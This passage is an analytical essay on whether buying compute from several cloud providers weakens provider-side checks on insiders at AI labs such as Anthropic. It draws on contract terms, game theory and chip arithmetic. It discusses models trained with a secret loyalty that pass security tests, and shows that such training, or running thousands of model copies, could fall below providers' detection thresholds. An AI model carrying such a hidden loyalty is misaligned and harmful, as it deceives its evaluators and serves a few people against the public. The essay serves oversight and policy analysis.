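The lab itself is likely to have the most complete record. Anthropic's software for assigning jobs to clouds could hardly work without a record of what is running where. The engineers who operate it can presumably see the total every minute, and the name of each job. Anthropic's finance staff have the invoices from every supplier. Using many clouds has given Anthropic a reason to build a central record that none of its providers has.

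These people are well placed to notice an unauthorized job, but they are also colleagues or subordinates of whoever started it. If a senior manager is responsible, an engineer who notices may have nobody safe to tell inside the company, but can become a whistleblower and report it outside. In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft acted after people with inside information had talked to journalists. Such reports can be detailed and quick, but they are not guaranteed, and an engineer may see a strange job without knowing that it lacks approval.

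Outside evaluators who work within a lab would be a more regular source. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic is willing to host them on its own initiative. A lab could withdraw a voluntary invitation if relations went bad, whereas the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would be there by law.

To be useful against insiders, evaluators would need access to the software's record of what runs where and the list of approved jobs, as well as the models. They would also need permission to ask the people named on that list whether they approved the jobs, and someone outside the lab to report to. An evaluator with all of this could compare the chips in use everywhere with the work the lab has authorized, which a cloud company can't do. An evaluator who only tested models for dangerous abilities might never look at the chips.

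| Who has the information | Coverage | Delay | Detail | Independence from the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of Anthropic's filings | All providers | About a month after the quarter, on recent form | Spending and commitments | Low; the lab writes them, auditors check yearly accounts |
| Readers of suppliers' filings, for OpenAI | Partial | Months | Contract values, often without the customer's name | Fairly high |
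| Chip makers | One make of chip | At delivery | Chips shipped, not always who uses them | Mixed; some invest in the labs |
| Investors and directors | All providers | Weeks to months | Gigawatts, spending, sometimes its division | Low; managers supply the figures |
| Lenders | Usually one site or block of chips | Set by the loan terms | Chips, rent, location | Fairly high |
| Auditors | All providers | Up to a year | Contracts and invoices | Fairly high, but the lab pays them |
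| Outside estimators | Most large sites | Months | Capacity, with wide ranges | High, except where they use the lab's figures |
| The lab's own staff | All providers | Almost none | Individual jobs | None |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they have seen | Unpredictable | Possibly individual jobs | High once they go outside |
| Embedded evaluators | All providers, if given access | Days, if given access | Individual jobs, if given access | Higher if the law guarantees their access |

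Premise 4 is therefore false for spending, at least at Anthropic, and only roughly true for capacity, which outsiders can estimate within wide limits. It holds for operations and individual jobs, except inside the labs, where someone almost certainly adds up the parts.

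## Whether buying from many providers weakens a check on insiders

A provider can act as a check on insiders only if it notices that something is wrong, is willing to act against one of its largest customers, and can stop the work. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the check would work one time in eight. Buying from many providers affects each condition differently, and the effect also depends on what the insiders are doing.

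### What insiders might do, and how many chips it takes

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and the paper describes three ways AI could remove that need. Political and military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI project could train a secret loyalty into its models. Those models would pass security tests, then act on that loyalty once an army was using them. Senior people could also keep exclusive access to systems that are better than any human at hacking, weapons development, persuasion or planning.

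A model with a secret loyalty does its damage on other people's machines, so a lab's compute provider could at most detect the training that put it there. That training might be tiny. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment the model learns from. Amazon's Ergo uses about 55 billion weights for any one fragment, so training such a model on another billion fragments would take:

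6 × 5.5 × 10¹⁰ weights × 10⁹ fragments ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations

At the speed assumed for the hypothetical lab with four providers, that would take one chip 230 hours, or a thousand chips 14 minutes. A loyalty that survives testing might need far more training, but even a thousand times as much would take a thousand chips only ten days.

Running a finished model is cheap too, at about two operations per weight for each fragment. If a chip achieves 10% of an H100's peak speed:

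9.9 × 10¹³ operations per second ÷ 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations per fragment ≈ 900 fragments per second

One chip could run 18 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second, so a thousand chips could run 18,000 copies. The lab's best model might be ten times as large, which would cut the number to 1,800, but that would still give one person the equivalent of a large staff.

| What the insider does | Chips and time | Share of all the lab's chips | Share at provider A | Share at provider D |
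|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a new frontier model (10²⁷ operations) | 200,000 for 145 days | 20% | 50% | More than D supplies |
| Trains a private model on the scale of GPT-4o | 20,000 for 30 days | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Runs 18,000 copies of a model like Ergo | 1,000 for as long as needed | 0.1% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Trains a secret loyalty into that model (a billion fragments) | 1,000 for 14 minutes | 0.1% | 0.25% | 1% |

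The bottom two rows are a serious problem for premise 5, that the overall figure is what would reveal misuse by insiders. The load at each provider was assumed to vary by 5% from day to day, so even D would miss a job that takes 1% of its chips, and someone who knew the exact total would have no chance of noticing it. The premise can only be true of misuse that takes tens of thousands of chips, and even then the figure would show the size of a job but not whether the lab approved it.

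### What splitting takes away

Suppose five providers have all noticed something odd about the same lab. Speaking up is costly, because the provider may be wrong and may lose the customer, and all five benefit if any one of them does it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. A sole provider will speak up whenever the benefit to it is greater than the cost. With several providers, each has a reason to wait for the others. If c is the cost to the one that speaks, b the benefit to each when somebody does, and n the number of providers, then in the equilibrium where all of them behave alike:

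chance that nobody speaks = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If the loss from speaking up is half the benefit, two providers both stay silent 25% of the time, and five all stay silent 42% of the time. A sole provider in the same position would always speak up.

Companies don't really decide this way, and the model leaves out the blame a provider would face if it had kept quiet before a disaster. The model also assumes that each provider knows the others have noticed. A provider would probably know only that the others had said nothing, which it could easily take as a sign that nothing was wrong.

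Splitting work among providers also limits what any one of them can stop. Provider D can switch off 10% of the lab's chips, and provider A can switch off 40%. If D shuts down the thousand chips an insider is using, the insider can restart the job at A. Copying a trillion-weight model over a fast link takes a minute and a half, and a lab with Anthropic's software for placing work on different clouds wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Shutting down a small job is therefore nearly useless unless D also warns the other three providers.

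### How quickly a lab could replace a provider

A job that needs 200,000 chips is much harder to move because chips are scarce. The fastest large addition on record is Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Within the month, SpaceX gave Anthropic use of all of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts. SpaceX could do this only because the site was already running and it had moved its own training elsewhere.

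Amazon would be harder to replace. Its two main campuses for Anthropic had the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so Anthropic would have needed two or three sites like Colossus 1 to be available at the same time. Otherwise it would have had to wait for new sites to be built, which takes about two years for the largest ones.

Capacity that Anthropic has already ordered might not arrive in time to help. About $213.8 billion of its commitments are conditional or carry termination rights. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that Anthropic expects to pay only 2% of that sum by the end of September 2027, so most of the machines presumably come later. Anthropic has also warned investors that some suppliers may deliver late, or not at all, if they can't get outside financing.

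A large provider that withdrew could therefore hurt a lab for a year or more, while the lab could probably cover the loss of a small one by paying more for short-term compute. But losing even a large provider would not necessarily stop the insiders. A lab that lost provider A would still have 60% of its chips, whereas a lab that lost its only provider would have to stop work. If the insiders run the lab, they decide what to cut, and they would be unlikely to start with their own project.

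### What the contracts allow

Most of what is public about the big cloud contracts concerns when the customer can leave. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end its Microsoft agreement over a serious breach that Microsoft doesn't fix, and can cancel the part covering any capacity Microsoft never delivered.

A supplier can act as a check only if it has the right to cut off the customer. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets AWS suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability, and AWS's acceptable-use policy forbids attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic's terms may differ, because a customer that commits $110 billion can negotiate its own.

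Terms like these would cover an insider who used rented machines to break into other companies, but they would not obviously cover an unapproved training run. Amazon's customer is the lab, which has paid for the chips. If a senior executive ordered the run, then as far as Amazon could tell, the customer approved it. The insider would have broken the lab's internal rules, but Amazon has no duty to enforce those rules and may never have read them.

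SpaceX has a clearer way out of its deal with Anthropic, though the companies' accounts of it have changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX relied on the 90-day exit described in its prospectus when it explained to the US securities regulator why it hadn't filed the agreements. *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* (The Next Web) reports that Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with a 90-day exit after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

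Anthropic's prospectus has longer terms. Zinner reports that neither company can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. In early December 2026, SpaceX therefore has no ordinary right to cancel, and it could withdraw the first block of machines in April 2027 at the earliest.

Ninety days is also too slow for an emergency. In that time, 20,000 chips perform:

20,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

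That is more than Epoch AI's highest estimate for training GPT-4o. An insider could finish training a private model of that size before the notice period ended.

Musk has claimed a faster remedy. He wrote on X that SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was missing from the formal press release. If the contract does contain it, SpaceX has something close to a kill switch, and Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Musk runs a competing lab and has said that SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce. If he did reclaim them, outsiders would struggle to tell whether he did it to protect the public or because he wanted the chips.

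Heim and colleagues would give providers less discretion. They use "enforcement" to mean restricting the compute of a customer who has broken a rule, and they compare it to aviation law, which requires airlines to refuse boarding to passengers who commit specified violations. The law already requires compute providers to report child sexual abuse material. No comparable rule specifies when a provider must report or cut off a lab because of its insiders, so each provider would have to decide for itself and bear the consequences of a mistake.

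### What splitting adds

If any one of several providers can raise the alarm, an insider needs all of them to miss the misuse or keep quiet about it. Suppose a sole provider has a 10% chance of noticing and speaking up. Five independent providers, each with a chance p, match it when:

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.10

p = 1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 2.1%

Five providers together can be as good at detecting misconduct by insiders as a sole provider, even if each is almost five times worse at it. This assumes that they only need to raise the alarm. A provider that supplies 10% of a lab's chips can't stop much by itself, but it can warn the lab's directors or the government as effectively as one that supplies all of them.

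By similar reasoning, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's models have a secret loyalty, the others' may not.

A sole provider may also have strong reasons to keep quiet. When Microsoft was OpenAI's only provider, it was also a major investor and had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, so exposing the lab's leaders would have damaged one of Microsoft's most valuable holdings. Close ties of this kind led Heim and colleagues to warn about collusion. Additional providers may have less to lose by speaking up.

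Adding providers has not removed the conflict at Anthropic. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10.0 billion of its shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under one signed in April. Amazon has also promised up to $15 billion in further financing, which Anthropic can draw in steps of $5 billion as it meets milestones for the compute capacity it gets from Amazon. Microsoft owns shares too. Agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap, and even a 10% stake in a company this valuable is worth protecting.

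A provider that owns no part of a lab can still depend on it for revenue. One unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 34.5% of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. If so, a SpaceX employee who raised a suspicion about Anthropic would be asking managers to risk about a third of the company's revenue. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but gets a much smaller fraction of its revenue from it, so in that respect Amazon is freer to act than SpaceX.

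Withdrawing service would be expensive for any provider. Anthropic pays the three big clouds as they deliver capacity, Sean notes, so a provider that stopped delivering would put the rest of its contract at risk. Cutting off service would also harm innocent businesses. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that pay for what they use, according to Kahn, and some of them reach Claude through the same cloud that would be cutting Anthropic off. A provider can reduce the harm by suspending only the machines it suspects, much as Microsoft disabled particular services for an Israeli military unit in 2025.

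The big cloud providers also compete with the labs, which gives them a reason to speak up. But the same rivalry might make people doubt an accusation that Google made against Anthropic, and Google's lawyers would know that.

### Why five providers may count as fewer

The 2.1% figure assumes that each of the five providers has a separate chance to notice. If an insider puts the whole job on one provider's machines, the other four have nothing to notice, so the host alone needs a 10% chance to match the sole provider. It might reach that for a large job, which would make up a larger share of its records than of a sole provider's. For a job on a thousand chips, the host's chance is probably close to zero, as the sole provider's was.

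Even when the job is spread over all five, they may share a blind spot. Suppose that 80% of the time the insider makes the work look so ordinary that no provider could catch it. Each provider's 2.1% then comes entirely from the other 20% of cases, in which its chance is about 10.4%. The chance that at least one speaks up is:

0.2 × (1 − (1 − 0.104)⁵) ≈ 8.5%

This is not much worse than 10%. If the providers always reach the same conclusion, however, five are no better than one, and the chance falls much further, to 2.1%. That could happen quite easily, because a provider that noticed something strange would probably first ask its contact at the lab, and a senior insider could give all five the same reassuring answer.

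The providers also do business with one another. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* describes how Google rents chips from SpaceX, so one of Anthropic's largest suppliers is a customer of another. CoreWeave supplies machines that Google resells to OpenAI. A company that can measure how the machines are used but has no contract with the lab may reasonably think that asking questions is the other company's job.

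### Three kinds of misuse

Splitting compute among providers makes little difference to whether one of them would notice a large secret training run. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take half of provider A's chips or two-thirds of provider B's, and the host could measure it about as well as a sole provider could. Neither a host nor a sole provider would know that the run was unauthorized. Hundreds of people at the lab would probably know that a run this large existed, so the insider would have to be a leader with a cover story, and a provider's engineers would have no better reason to doubt that story than the lab's own staff. A host that did doubt it could stop the run alone. The insider would then need 200,000 chips somewhere else, which in the hypothetical lab means taking them from approved work at the other large provider, and colleagues who lost their machines might start asking questions.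 Splitting still weakens the check a little, because a sole provider could have stopped the run for good. It weakens the check more if the run is mostly reinforcement learning, because the insider can spread that work over several providers, and to most of them it will look like inference.

Splitting purchases among providers does little to weaken the check on insiders who quietly use an existing model, because even a sole provider would be unlikely to notice the extra usage. A thousand chips fall within the normal variation at one provider or at five. A provider is most likely to hear about this kind of misuse from a victim. If an insider's copies of the model break into a bank from rented machines, the bank may trace the attack to an internet address that belongs to AWS and complain. AWS can look up which customer was using that address and suspend the machines under its acceptable-use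 policy. This works just as well when AWS supplies a tenth of the lab's chips, because the address identifies the provider. Having several providers only makes it easier for the insider to continue on another one's machines. Insiders who use the model for planning or persuasion, or to train a secret loyalty into its successor, may leave no victim who could complain.

Splitting compute across providers matters most if a lab's leaders openly seize control of the lab, for example by defying a court order or refusing to leave when the directors dismiss them. Everyone would notice, so the check would depend only on whether the providers are willing and able to stop the work.

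Providers' willingness to act as a check would depend partly on who seemed to be in charge. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the shareholder votes in elections for the rest. If the board dismissed a chief executive who refused to leave, Amazon and Google might get opposite instructions from two groups that both claimed to speak for their customer. Their own shares have no votes, so they couldn't settle the dispute as shareholders. It would be easiest for them to keep the machines running until a court decided, which would benefit whoever controlled the models.

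Suppose each provider has an 80% chance of cutting off the leaders, independently of the others. A sole provider then shuts down everything with a probability of 80%. For four providers to shut down everything, all of them have to act:

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

On the other hand, a sole provider has a 20% chance of siding with the leaders, which would leave them with every chip, while four providers all side with them only about once in 600 times. On average, the leaders keep a fifth of their compute either way, so which arrangement is safer depends on how much they need. Four providers are safer if the leaders need most of the lab's chips, for example to train a much stronger model before anyone else can. One provider is safer if a fraction is enough, because with four there is a 59% chance that at least one keeps serving them, and even D's 100,000 chips could run 1.8 million copies of a model like Ergo.

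A government order would remove most of this difference. If the law required every provider to cut the leaders off and each had a 99% chance of complying, there would be a 96% chance of shutting down everything with four providers, compared with 99% with one. The order would have to cover the machines abroad and any that the lab leases for itself, and it would have to reach the providers before the leaders copied the model elsewhere.
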